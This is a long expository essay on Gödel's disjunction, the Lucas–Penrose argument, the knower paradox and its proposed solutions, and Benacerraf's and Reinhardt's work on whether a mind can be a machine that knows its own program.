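Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, which is all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, which is all the mathematics people can prove. Let K be the arithmetical part of subjective mathematics, meaning the sentences of arithmetic that an idealised mathematician can prove by any means. The proof is as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine lists exactly the sentences in K. This already assumes that K is a definite set, so that each sentence either belongs to it or does not.
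2. K includes PA and everything that follows by logic from its own members, so K is the set of theorems of some formal system S. Here the mathematician needs unlimited time and memory, because most of those consequences are too long for anyone to read.
3. Every sentence in K is true. S is therefore consistent, and Con(S), written out using the machine's program, is true. Here the mathematician must never make a mistake.
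4. By the second incompleteness theorem, S does not prove Con(S), so Con(S) is not in K.
5. The negation of Con(S) is false, so it is not in K either.
6. The mathematician can neither prove nor refute Con(S), and the corresponding Diophantine problem is absolutely unsolvable.

So if a machine lists K, there is an unsolvable problem. Assuming that K is consistent is enough for the argument through step 4, but step 5 needs K to be free of at least some kinds of falsehood.

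Gödel's argument requires only that Con(S) be true, which it is if the mathematician makes no mistakes, whether or not she knows that she is consistent. Lucas also needed to know that he was consistent, because he wanted to assert the machine's Gödel sentence himself.

Gödel argued that someone who sees with certainty that all the axioms of a system are correct also sees that the system is consistent. She therefore knows something the system does not prove, so she cannot consistently claim that it contains all of mathematics. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) shows that Lucas's argument is in effect a version of this weaker claim. But a machine might list K without anyone being able to see that everything it lists is true. In that case, Gödel said, people would mistake their inability to understand themselves for the inexhaustibility of their minds.

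This mistake is easy to make because people do keep getting past the limits of the systems they know. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on up through set theory. Gödel insisted that none of these consistency sentences is absolutely undecidable. But S, like the system in Lucas's argument, already contains everything the mathematician could prove this way.

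### Which half Gödel believed

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable. Sieg notes that as early as 1939, Gödel claimed that machines could never replace mathematicians. But he didn't think he could prove that the mind surpasses machines. According to Hao Wang's record of their conversations, he expected a clear proof once someone had solved the liar paradox and the others that arise when concepts such as truth apply to themselves.

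In a 1972 note, Gödel tried another route, through set theory, and explored whether people might be able to produce ever stronger axioms of infinity by a method that no machine could carry out. He also complained that Turing had overlooked that the mind is constantly developing. Sieg considers this unfair, because Turing had not tried to show in 1936 that mental procedures never go beyond mechanical ones. Development alone also doesn't take a mind beyond machines, since a computer running a fixed program can learn too.

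Gödel thought that both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, it is more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics is not a human creation, because a creator knows every property of what he has made. Neither inference is as strong as the proof of the disjunction. In *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, Avron (2020) objects that the inference about the brain depends on the physical claim that no object can compute what a Turing machine cannot. The evidence that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm doesn't support this stronger claim. Penrose thinks that the mind does something non-computational and that the brain's physics explains it. The inference about creation seems to me even weaker, because a programmer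 can write every line of a program without knowing whether it will ever halt.

### Koellner's precise version

The word "provable" is doing a lot of work in step 2 and step 3, and Gödel never set out the principles that govern it. Koellner does so with a formal system called EAT. It contains PA, standard axioms for arithmetical truth, and an operator that turns any sentence φ into Kφ, "φ is absolutely provable". Four principles govern the operator:

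- Every truth of elementary logic is absolutely provable.
- If φ → ψ and φ are both absolutely provable, so is ψ.
- If φ is absolutely provable, then φ.
- If φ is absolutely provable, then it is absolutely provable that φ is absolutely provable.

The axioms of EAT also count as absolutely provable. William Reinhardt showed in 1986 that the disjunction is a theorem of EAT, so Gödel was right to call it mathematically established, at least for anyone who accepts these principles.

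The same principles do not prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Reinhardt proved that EAT remains consistent if one adds the claim that some machine lists exactly what is absolutely provable. Koellner concludes that Lucas needs a further assumption, and he cannot find one in what Lucas and the early Penrose say.

The principles also do not establish that there are unsolvable problems. If Kφ is read as "φ is true", all four principles hold and every arithmetical truth is absolutely provable, so no problem is unsolvable. EAT therefore proves that at least one half of Gödel's disjunction is true, but it does not prove either half.

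Strengthening EAT by assuming that the idealised mathematician can tell which systems are consistent would assume a great deal, as Koellner shows using the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no number has a certain checkable property. If it is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so PA with the hypothesis added as an axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could always recognise consistency could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis and every other problem of this form. As in Lucas's case, crediting the mathematician with this ability assumes that she is not a machine.

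### Whether K is well defined

Koellner grants these principles for the sake of argument. He is sceptical of the terms of the debate, which he compares to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario. EAT shows what follows if absolute provability obeys the four principles, but it does not show that people have any ability that obeys them.

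Avron rejects the disjunction because it assumes, without mathematical proof, that K is a definite set. By Tarski's theorem, no formal system proves exactly the truths of arithmetic. So for any set X of arithmetical sentences, either X is not the set of truths or X is not the set of theorems of any formal system. This is certain but trivial, and it applies to people only if K is substituted for X.

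Avron also collects thirteen formulations of the claim that minds surpass machines, three of them from Gödel's lecture, and argues that no two are equivalent. Some are about the brain, some about "the human mind", and some about the theorems people can prove. The proof supports at most a claim about theorems, but writers then move from that claim to more exciting ones about minds and brains.

Avron quotes other philosophers and logicians who have similar doubts. George Boolos thought it far from obvious what it means to say that the human mind, or even one person's mind, is a Turing machine. Solomon Feferman doubted that many mathematicians would find the concept of the human mind mathematically clear. Timothy Williamson called Gödel's talk of "the human mind" dangerously misleading, though he allowed that it might work better if all normal people had the same intellectual competence and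 differed only through accidental limits on performance. Stewart Shapiro criticised the idealisation and argued that no mechanist thesis is precise enough for Gödel's theorems to undermine.

Disagreements between mathematicians illustrate the problem. Suppose one set theorist finds a strong axiom of infinity evident and another does not. The first can prove that ZFC with this axiom is consistent, which is a statement of arithmetic, and the second may have no way to prove it. Their versions of K then differ, even though both are competent and neither has made a slip. Gödel told Wang that he meant an individual mind with an unlimited life span, but what an individual can prove depends on what she learns from others. Avron doubts that an immortal Archimedes, working alone, would ever have discovered Gödel's theorems.

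Gödel foresaw part of this objection. He claimed that the disjunction holds whatever one's philosophy of mathematics, and that the different schools would disagree only about which half is true. Avron replies that each school would be accepting a different thesis in the same words. Both claims can be right. The six steps apply to any exact standard of proof that never leads to falsehood, but each standard determines its own K and so yields a separate disjunction.

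Predicative mathematics, which treats infinity as a process that is never completed, is an example. Avron thinks it is exactly the part of mathematics that is absolutely certain. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that, they claimed, prove just the arithmetical sentences a strict predicativist can prove. If they were right, a machine can list every arithmetical sentence she can prove, and there is a true consistency sentence that she cannot prove. Feferman thought he could know that this sentence is true, because he did not restrict himself to her methods. The problem is therefore unsolvable by her standard, which is a much weaker claim than that it is "absolutely" unsolvable in Gödel's sense.

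### Allowing for mistakes

Even if K is well defined, real mathematicians make mistakes, and step 3 assumes they make none. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, proves a disjunction without this assumption. He replaces the mathematician with an "agent", which can be anything that receives coded questions and gives coded answers. Each question describes a computer program and asks whether it halts or runs forever. The agent may be wrong almost every time, and may answer differently when the same program is described in a different code.

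According to the theorem, either no software reproduces the agent's answers, or the agent fails to choose the true option on a specific question. If software reproduced the answers and the agent always chose correctly, the software would decide for every program whether it halts, which Turing proved no software can do.

Charlesworth has to make the agent choose between the two options because an agent that said yes to every statement would affirm every truth, along with every falsehood, and a simple program could copy it. Gödel's unsolvable problem is one that no humanly conceivable proof would settle. But Charlesworth's theorem drops the assumption of infallibility, so a single careless answer to an easy question is enough to satisfy the corresponding half. People certainly give careless answers, so the theorem is true of them for a reason from which we learn little about the limits of proof.

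Savelyev's *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (2022) instead allows mistakes that are later corrected. Its machines can withdraw assertions, like the self-correcting programs that escape Lucas's argument, and the paper studies the sentences they assert for good. Such a machine could assert of every Diophantine equation that it has no solution, and withdraw the assertion if a search finds one. The assertions that remain are exactly the true ones, and no machine that never withdraws an assertion can list exactly these.

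If K consists of what people would accept in the long run, after correcting their errors, then perhaps no machine lists K even if people are machines. The first alternative in Gödel's disjunction would then be true, but it would not show that minds surpass machines.

Savelyev therefore proves a version that covers machines of this kind. Let H be the set of arithmetical sentences that humanity eventually accepts and never gives up, and suppose that PA follows from H. Then at least one of three things is true: no machine that can withdraw its assertions produces H in the long run, H is not 1-consistent, or some true arithmetical sentence does not follow from H. A set is 1-consistent if it is consistent and never implies that some number has a mechanically checkable property while also implying, of each particular number, that it lacks the property. Consistency alone would not be enough, because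 machines that can withdraw their assertions can produce some complete and consistent extensions of PA in the long run.

On this version, people can be wrong for centuries, as long as the errors that matter eventually disappear. What people can prove can also grow as they learn, which answers part of Avron's complaint that minds are not static. Savelyev finds it plausible that the errors will disappear because human knowledge seems to converge on truth. This assumes that humanity survives forever and its mathematical consensus settles down, so H is still an idealisation, though of a whole species instead of a single mathematician.

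## The knower paradox: why knowing that one's knowledge is true leads to contradiction

The knower paradox arises from the sentence "This sentence is known to be false." If it is true, somebody knows that it is false, and since nobody can know something untrue, it is false. So it can't be true. But anyone who has followed this reasoning knows that the sentence is false, which is what the sentence says, so it is also true.

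Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, arrived at this paradox, now called the knower, from an older puzzle about a surprise examination. A teacher tells her class that there will be an exam next week and that on the morning of the exam they won't know it is coming. The students argue that no such exam is possible. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, connects the two puzzles by noting that the announcement can be read as saying that either there will be an exam the students don't foresee, or they can't know this very announcement. Removing the exam from the announcement leaves a sentence about whether anyone knows that very sentence.

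If the argument sets a limit, it applies to anyone who reasons about her own knowledge, because the argument doesn't mention machines or formal systems. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim even uses it to argue against the idea of a being that knows everything.

### The derivation line by line

To make the argument exact, add a new predicate K to the language of PA, and let K(φ) mean that a certain reasoner, Ruth, knows φ. As with □, K strictly applies to the code number of φ. The argument uses three principles about Ruth:

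- Factivity: K(φ) → φ. Whatever Ruth knows is true.
- Knowledge of factivity: K(K(φ) → φ). Ruth knows, of each sentence, that if she knows it then it is true.
- Closure: if Ruth knows φ, and PA proves ψ from φ, then Ruth knows ψ.

PA now has K in its vocabulary but no axioms about K. The fixed-point lemma still applies and yields a sentence D that amounts to "Ruth knows that this sentence is false".

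1. D ↔ K(¬D), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. K(¬D) → ¬D, by factivity.
3. D → ¬D, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬D, from line 3, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. K(K(¬D) → ¬D), by knowledge of factivity.
6. K(¬D), from line 5 by closure, because lines 1 to 4 show how to prove ¬D in PA from the sentence K(¬D) → ¬D.
7. D, from lines 1 and 6.
8. Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other.

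Jerzak starts from a sentence equivalent to "Ruth does not know this sentence". ¬D is such a sentence, so the result is the same.

Lines 1 to 4 use only factivity to show that ¬D is true and that Ruth doesn't know it. These two claims don't contradict each other, and an onlooker can accept both, just as everyone except Lucas could assert Whiteley's sentence about Lucas. The problem arises when Ruth works through these lines herself. She then has a proof of ¬D, and if that proof gives her knowledge of ¬D, then ¬D is false.

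Gödel's disjunction required a mathematician with unlimited time who never makes mistakes, but Ruth only has to know one instance of factivity, the one about ¬D, and follow one short proof.

### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Richard Montague published a version that replaces knowledge of factivity and closure with a single rule, necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves K(φ). The idea is that whatever one has proved, one knows. As Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, states the theorem, which he credits to John Myhill as well, it applies to any theory S that includes Robinson arithmetic, a weak system that lacks PA's induction axioms. If S proves K(φ) → φ for every φ and obeys necessitation, S is inconsistent. The proof takes five lines:

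1. S ⊢ D ↔ K(¬D), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. S ⊢ K(¬D) → ¬D, by factivity.
3. S ⊢ ¬D, from lines 1 and 2.
4. S ⊢ K(¬D), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. S ⊢ D, from lines 1 and 4, which contradicts line 3.

Montague's theorem holds for any predicate K, including one defined in arithmetic. It therefore applies to T, the system whose axioms include reflection for T itself. In this case, K is provability in T, factivity is reflection, and necessitation is the derivability condition P1.

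PA⁺, which has reflection only for PA, is not one of them. If K means provability in PA, then PA⁺ proves K(φ) → φ for every φ, but necessitation fails because some theorems of PA⁺ have no proof in PA. Necessitation causes a contradiction only when it applies to conclusions that depend on factivity.

### Thomason's theorem about belief

One might hope to avoid the paradox by claiming less. People's beliefs are sometimes false, so factivity doesn't hold for belief. But Richmond Thomason showed in *A note on syntactical treatments of modality* (1980) that a believer who trusts her own beliefs is in trouble anyway. Write B(φ) for "Ruth believes φ". Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge and Belief*, lists the assumptions, which hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

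- B(B(φ) → φ). Ruth believes that if she believes φ, then φ is true.
- B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)). If she believes an implication and its antecedent, she believes the consequent.
- B(φ) whenever φ is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic.
- B(φ) → B(B(φ)). She believes that she believes what she believes.
- ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ). She never believes an outright contradiction.

These assumptions are jointly inconsistent. Let D now be a sentence for which arithmetic proves D ↔ B(¬D). As in the knower derivation, arithmetic proves that if B(¬D) → ¬D, then ¬D. Ruth believes this theorem, and because she trusts herself, she believes B(¬D) → ¬D, so she believes ¬D. By the fourth assumption, she also believes B(¬D). But arithmetic proves that B(¬D) implies D, so she believes D. She therefore believes D ∧ ¬D, which the last assumption rules out.

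The contradiction in the knower paradox follows from principles that seem true of knowledge. Thomason's proof, without its last assumption, shows only that Ruth has contradictory beliefs, which could just be a fact about her. But given the other assumptions, she would then believe every sentence. People don't, so at least one of those assumptions is false of them. The most likely candidates are those that make Ruth believe all the consequences of her beliefs. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (Cross 2001) claimed a similar result without any such idealisation, but Cross later acknowledged technical mistakes in several lemmas and one theorem and posted corrections.

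### The same derivation for provability

If we replace K in the knower derivation with □, where □ means provability in some sound system S, then ¬D is equivalent in S to ¬□¬D. This makes ¬D a Gödel sentence for S.

| Step | Ruth's knowledge | Provability in a sound system S |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | D ↔ K(¬D) | D ↔ □¬D |
| Factivity | K(¬D) → ¬D holds | □¬D → ¬D holds, because S is sound |
| Result so far | ¬D is true | ¬D is true |
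| Knowledge of factivity | Ruth knows K(¬D) → ¬D | S does not prove □¬D → ¬D |
| Closure | Ruth knows ¬D, so D is true | No proof of ¬D follows, so there is no contradiction |

The fourth step makes the difference. By Löb's theorem, S proves □¬D → ¬D only if it proves ¬D. But ¬D is S's Gödel sentence, which S doesn't prove if it is consistent. The assumption that S proves □φ → φ plays the same role in the proof of Löb's theorem as knowledge of factivity does here.

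The meaning of "S proves φ" doesn't require S to prove that its own theorems are true. But part of what "know" means is that one can know only what is true, and anyone who understands the word seems able to know that.

If S did prove □¬D → ¬D, it would be inconsistent, but people could describe that inconsistency without contradicting themselves. They can't do the same with Ruth, because they have assumed that everything she knows is true.

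The derivation uses no other facts about Ruth, so she could be a person or a robot. Lucas therefore can't cite unrestricted self-trust as something that people have and machines lack. Someone who holds all three principles and reasons about her own knowledge in ordinary logic contradicts herself. If she gives up one of the principles, she accepts a restriction that a designer could also build into a machine.

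According to Jerzak, nobody seriously considers giving up factivity. The other responses all have some drawback for a person who says "what I know is true".

### Making knowledge an operator

Montague concluded that a modality such as necessity should not be treated as a predicate. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, describes this as the current wisdom but disputes it. An operator, like "not", attaches directly to a sentence to make a longer one. A predicate attaches to a name of a sentence, or to a variable that ranges over sentences. If K is an operator, the language has no formula K(x), so the fixed-point lemma cannot produce D. Koellner's system EAT treats K as an operator, so it can include both factivity and the claim that factivity is absolutely provable without contradiction.

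An operator, however, cannot express general claims about knowledge, such as Jerzak's examples "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too" and "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday". Ruth also can't say that everything she knows is true, although she can assert Kφ → φ for any particular φ.

The protection also disappears if the language gets self-reference in some other way. Perlis shows in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that logics with operators are no better protected from paradox than those with predicates once both have equal means of self-reference. The inconsistency Ahrenbach finds in the standard logics of knowledge arises in the same way. Since people can easily talk about their own sentences, calling knowledge an operator doesn't explain how they avoid the paradox.

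A compromise keeps the predicate but applies the principles only to some sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that Montague's principles for knowledge and Thomason's for belief are both consistent with arithmetic if they are restricted to "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, K applies only to the codes of other regular sentences, built up step by step from sentences that don't mention knowledge. D isn't regular, because it refers to itself. The restriction also excludes an example from Bolander, that a user believes the system only utters what it believes, because this applies a belief predicate to whatever the system says.

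In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the consistency result to sentences that generalise over a designated class of other sentences. In Bolander's models, that class is the regular sentences. Ruth can then make a general claim about her knowledge of regular sentences. That claim isn't regular, so it doesn't cover itself, which puts her in much the same position as PA⁺.

### Levels of knowledge

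In 1983, C. Anthony Anderson proposed splitting knowledge into levels, with K₀ for the lowest, K₁ for the next, and so on. Each level is factive, but Ruth's knowledge that a level is factive belongs to the next level up. Let D₀ be the sentence "Ruth knows₀ that D₀ is false." She can prove ¬D₀, but the proof relies on the factivity of K₀, so it gives her only knowledge₁ of ¬D₀. There is no contradiction, because ¬D₀ rules out only her knowing₀ that D₀ is false.

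This is an attractive description of what happens when someone thinks about the paradox. She first sees that she can't know ¬D₀ in the sense the sentence uses, then, by reflecting on that, comes to know it in a further sense. But *Three solutions to the knower paradox* argues that Anderson's proposal rests on an incorrect argument, and instead reads one of the standard provability logics as a logic of knowledge.

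Ruth's claim that everything she knows is true is also ambiguous. If she means everything she knows₅, she can know it at level 6. But she probably means everything she knows at any level. Let K* be knowledge at some level or other. K* is factive if every level is, and if Ruth knows at any level that K* is factive, the original derivation goes through for K*. So she cannot know at any level that all her levels are factive, even though understanding the proposal requires understanding that they are.

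### Giving up knowledge of factivity

Another possibility is that Ruth's knowledge is always true but she doesn't always know that it is. Knowledge is then like provability in a sound system. *The Knower Paradox in the Light of Provability Interpretations of Modal Logic* (Égré, 2002) examines how far the two are alike. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria* (de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) assesses three solutions that Égré draws from this comparison, based on work by Brian Skyrms, Anderson and Robert Solovay.

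The derivation uses knowledge of factivity only for ¬D, and Ruth might not mind making an exception for such a peculiar sentence. But if her knowledge also meets the derivability conditions, with K in place of □, then Löb's theorem applies to it, and she knows K(φ) → φ only when she already knows φ. Suppose she hasn't settled Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Then she doesn't know that if she knows Goldbach's conjecture, it is true. It is hard to believe that a person could understand the word "know" and not know that.

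Jerzak gives a reason to doubt that knowing factivity is as trivial as it looks, at least in the arithmetical version. Suppose 587 is the code of the sentence "some number equals 0". The corresponding instance of factivity is "if Ruth knows the sentence with code 587, then some number equals 0". To know this, Ruth has to know what knowledge is and which sentence 587 codes. Real people don't work out such codes, but an idealised mathematician could, because decoding is mechanical.

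The ordinary-language version of the paradox requires no decoding. Jerzak uses the starred sentence "You don't know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading." A reader can see which sentence that is, and she knows what it says. If she doesn't know that factivity holds here, it isn't because she has failed to do some arithmetic.

### Restricting closure

Closure looks like the most natural principle to doubt, since nobody knows everything that follows from what she knows, either because the proofs are too long or because she hasn't thought of them. In 1998 Stephen Maitzen argued for giving up closure. Jerzak reports that Charles Cross defended closure and blamed knowledge of factivity, and that Gabriel Uzquiano replied in 2004 that closure might be at fault.

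The usual objections to closure don't help much here. A historian may be justified in each of the thousand claims in her book but not in their conjunction, because small risks of error add up. The knower derivation applies closure to a single premise, so no risks accumulate. The proof also takes only four lines, so it isn't too long for Ruth.

Giving up closure in this case means Ruth can know a premise, correctly deduce a conclusion from it in a few steps, understand every step, and still not know the conclusion. This is a serious loss for a mathematician, because proof is her main way of gaining knowledge. Restricting closure only for sentences like D would leave ordinary mathematics unaffected, but the restriction would need a justification besides avoiding the paradox.

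### Weakening the logic

Jerzak keeps all three principles and changes the logic. He builds on theories of truth by Saul Kripke and Hartry Field in which a sentence can have the value 1, 0 or ½. Sentences such as "this sentence is untrue" get ½, and so does D. The derivation then fails at line 4 because a sentence with value ½ can imply its own negation without being false, so one can't conclude ¬D.

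Jerzak's system keeps modus ponens, which Priest's systems gave up, but gives up reductio, the rule that lets one reject an assumption because it leads to a contradiction. It also restricts the rule for proving "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. Purely arithmetical sentences always have the value 1 or 0, so Ruth can do arithmetic as before and has to be careful only when she reasons about truth and knowledge. Closure must also use the weaker logic, and factivity needs a special conditional of Field's whose meaning, Jerzak says, is nearly impossible to explain informally.

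So Ruth can know that what she knows is true, but only if she gives up some very ordinary ways of reasoning about it. Jerzak thinks this is worthwhile for everyday language but is less sure about mathematics. His models make every mathematical truth knowable, which fits Gödel's belief that no problem is absolutely unsolvable but conflicts with the view that a machine could list everything people can know.

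### Blaming truth

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, traces the paradox to a naive notion of truth, on which φ and "φ is true" are always interchangeable. Tarski had shown that this notion is contradictory in ordinary logic. Factivity says that what Ruth knows is true, but K(φ) → φ leaves out the word "true" and puts φ itself in its place. Stern puts the word back, writing T(φ) for "φ is true":

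- Everything known is true: for every sentence x, K(x) → T(x).
- If the theory proves T(φ), it also proves K(φ).

The second principle replaces Montague's necessitation, which required only a proof of φ. Combining these principles with a consistent theory of truth gives a consistent theory. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow, 2025) also presents a solution to the paradox, which reformulates the principle that knowledge requires truth.

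Stern's first principle, "everything I know is true", is the general claim that operators could not express, and it has no levels or exceptions. In ordinary logic, any consistent theory of truth has to give up either the step from φ to T(φ) or the step from T(φ) to φ for some sentences. The theory Stern uses, a descendant of Kripke's, gives up the first. Ruth can still prove ¬D, because K(¬D) implies T(¬D), which implies ¬D. But she can't prove that ¬D is true, so she can't conclude that she knows it, and there is no contradiction. The drawback is that she has to accept ¬D because she has proved it, while denying that she knows it.

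She also cannot use these principles to show that she knows that everything she knows is true. She would first have to prove T of this general claim, which covers paradoxical sentences too.

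## The view that a person may be a machine that cannot know its own program

Lucas tried to show that no machine can prove everything a person can. The Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf thought that Gödel's theorems support a weaker conclusion, that a person may be a machine, but if she is, there is something about that machine she can't prove. He reaches this conclusion in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, first published in 1967) by reconstructing Lucas's argument with every premise stated.

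### Benacerraf's objection

Take Ruth, the reasoner from the knower paradox, and let "prove" have the sense that Lucas needs, in which Ruth can prove only truths. Everything that follows from what she can prove is then consistent, and so is any part of it. Ruth can follow this reasoning herself, so she can prove it too. Now suppose that some program W meets three conditions:

- Ruth can prove that W lists the basic truths of arithmetic.
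- Ruth can prove that everything W lists follows from things she can prove.
- W does in fact list everything that follows from what she can prove.

By the second condition, Ruth can prove that W is consistent. She has the program and knows that it includes arithmetic, so she can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). By the third condition, W lists Con(W). It follows from the second incompleteness theorem that W is inconsistent. But everything W lists follows from what Ruth can prove, which is consistent.

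So no program meets all three conditions. Lucas concludes that the third always fails, and Benacerraf replies that one of the others might fail instead. The first two depend on what Ruth can prove about W, and they can fail even if W lists exactly what she can prove, because she may be unable to prove that it lists only such things. Benacerraf says that if Ruth is a machine, her nature prevents her from following Socrates' injunction to know herself.

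If a person is a machine, she can't prove both that her program includes basic arithmetic and that she can prove every statement it lists, even if somebody gives her the program as a description of a stranger. One person to whom Benacerraf explained this concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, but Benacerraf himself declined to take sides.

Benacerraf also stressed that it matters how a machine is presented to Lucas. If he sees only the theorems it outputs, he can't read off its program, and without the program he can't write down its Gödel sentence.

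### Lucas's replies

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered in 1996 that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence. But Lucas doesn't know that the program is consistent, and more computers can't in general give him that knowledge. Their help would be enough if the only problem were that the program is too long for one person to read, and Benacerraf did suggest that Ruth's program might be too complex for her to identify.

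Human helpers might know things that a computer doesn't, but then we have to say who counts as the prover. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, lists one fixed person, the mathematicians and humanity as candidates, and thinks that the choice matters little. That seems right here. If the helpers count as part of the prover, the relevant program is the one that lists what they can all prove together, and Benacerraf's three conditions apply to the whole group. If they don't count, they may be able to prove that Lucas's program is sound when he can't, but that would only show that the helpers are not his program, and nobody had claimed that they were.

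In his 1968 reply, Lucas had made two other objections. The first is that Benacerraf's mechanist is making an empty claim. The mechanist tells Lucas that Lucas is a machine and, when asked which machine, answers in effect "yourself". Lucas thought mechanism could worry us only if someone could, at least in principle, know the program and use it to predict what we do.

But the claim that some program lists what Ruth can prove has a substantive consequence. By Gödel's disjunction, if the claim is true and she proves only truths, there are arithmetical problems she can never settle. A mechanist could also name a program and support the claim that it is hers the way scientists support other claims. Shapiro (2006) notes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that if an idealised version of him is Turing machine e, it follows only that he can't *prove* he is e. He might still have very good inductive evidence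 for it.

Lucas's other objection is that the position is omega-inconsistent, meaning that it implies that some number has a property and also that each particular number lacks it. The mechanist says that some program represents Lucas, but Lucas says that for each particular program there is an argument that it doesn't. Benacerraf's argument shows something weaker. For each program, *if* the program lists what Ruth can prove, there is something about it that she can't prove. Lucas gets the stronger claim by assuming that once someone names a program, he could check whether he can prove everything it lists. No mechanical procedure can do this for every program, so he is again assuming that he can do something no machine can, which is what he set out to establish.

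### Epistemic arithmetic

Benacerraf wasn't sure that his own premises were safe. In an appendix, he took the principle that whatever he can prove is true, applied the usual diagonal construction to "I can prove", and derived a contradiction without mentioning machines. This argument is a version of the knower paradox, and he admitted that it cast serious doubt on what he had salvaged from Lucas's.

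We can ask the question without that contradiction in epistemic arithmetic, which William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed in the 1980s, because knowledge there is an operator. The system consists of PA and an operator K, which here means "Ruth knows that". It is EAT, the system from the discussion of Gödel's disjunction, without the axioms about truth. K obeys the same four principles, including closure and factivity. Ruth knows these principles too, so she knows Kφ → φ for every φ.

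Let Wₑ be the set of sentences that program number e lists. Reinhardt distinguished three claims that are easy to run together, and *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* sets them out as three grades of mechanism:

| Thesis | In symbols | Together with epistemic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: some program lists exactly what Ruth knows | ∃e (K = Wₑ) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
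| Strong: Ruth knows that some program does | K ∃e (K = Wₑ) | Consistent (Carlson) |
| Super strong: there is a particular program that Ruth knows does | ∃e K (K = Wₑ) | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

The second and third theses differ as knowing that somebody has won the lottery differs from knowing who. "K = Wₑ" is shorthand, because a single sentence using an operator can't express "everything Ruth knows". Reinhardt instead used one statement for each formula with a free variable. For the formula "program x runs forever", for instance, the third thesis is that there is a particular program that Ruth knows lists exactly those x for which she knows that program x runs forever.

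Mechanism is the weak thesis, which Lucas denies. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose may have seen an informal argument against the super strong thesis and taken it to refute the weak one.

### Why Ruth cannot know which program she is

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof of Reinhardt's negative result. Suppose Ruth knows that a particular program e lists exactly what she knows. Let G be the Gödel sentence of that program.

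1. G ↔ "program e never lists G", by the fixed-point lemma.
2. KG ↔ "program e lists G", because e lists exactly what Ruth knows.
3. KG ↔ ¬G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. KG → G, by factivity.
5. G, because if G were false, Ruth would know it by line 3, and it would be true by line 4.
6. KG, because Ruth knows everything that lines 1 to 5 relied on, and she knows what follows from it.
7. ¬G, from lines 3 and 6, which contradicts line 5.

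The fixed-point lemma didn't apply to K, because K is an operator, not a predicate. But "program e lists the sentence with code x" is an ordinary arithmetical predicate, and line 2 makes it equivalent to K. Once Ruth knows her program, she can use this predicate in place of "Ruth knows", and the knower paradox arises again.

Only line 6 depends on what Ruth knows about herself. If line 2 is true but she doesn't know it, lines 1 to 5 still show that G is true, and line 3 then shows that she doesn't know G. Gödel and Benacerraf had described this case, and it contains no contradiction. The same thing happens if she knows line 2 but not line 4.

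### A machine that knows that what it knows is true

Alexander adapts the simplest example of the first kind of knower from Timothy Carlson, who had simplified an argument of Shapiro's. In this work, saying that a machine "knows" a sentence means only that the sentence is on its list.

The construction starts with axioms that include PA, factivity, and statements that Ruth knows logic and arithmetic and draws the consequences. It then determines which sentences she knows, beginning with sentences that don't mention knowledge and working outward. Ruth knows φ if φ follows from the axioms *and* is true. This rule isn't circular, because φ is shorter than Kφ and the construction reaches φ first.

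Factivity now holds by definition. Alexander checks that the other axioms are true as well, so everything that follows from the axioms is true, and the condition "and φ is true" excludes nothing. Ruth therefore knows exactly what follows from the axioms, which a computer can list. She knows factivity because it is one of the axioms.

This machine is consistent, and its list contains "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ. The system T, whose axioms included reflection for T itself, was inconsistent because of a single such sentence. The difference is that T's axioms referred to provability in T by way of T's own program. If Ruth's program is e, her list contains Kφ → φ for every φ, but by Löb's theorem it contains "if program e lists φ, then φ" only when it already contains φ. She doesn't know that the sentences she knows are the ones program e lists. So a person who says "what I can prove is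 true" could be in Ruth's position rather than T's, even if she is a machine.

The example also refutes the charge of omega-inconsistency. It uses the ordinary numbers, and some particular program lists what Ruth knows, but there is no program that she knows to be hers.

### Carlson's theorem

The strong thesis also requires Ruth to know that some program lists what she knows. Reinhardt conjectured that this is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and Carlson proved it in 2000. The construction above doesn't easily extend to this case. If "some program lists what Ruth knows" becomes an axiom, we have to show that it is true, and the obvious proof assumes that everything that follows from the axioms is true, including this axiom itself.

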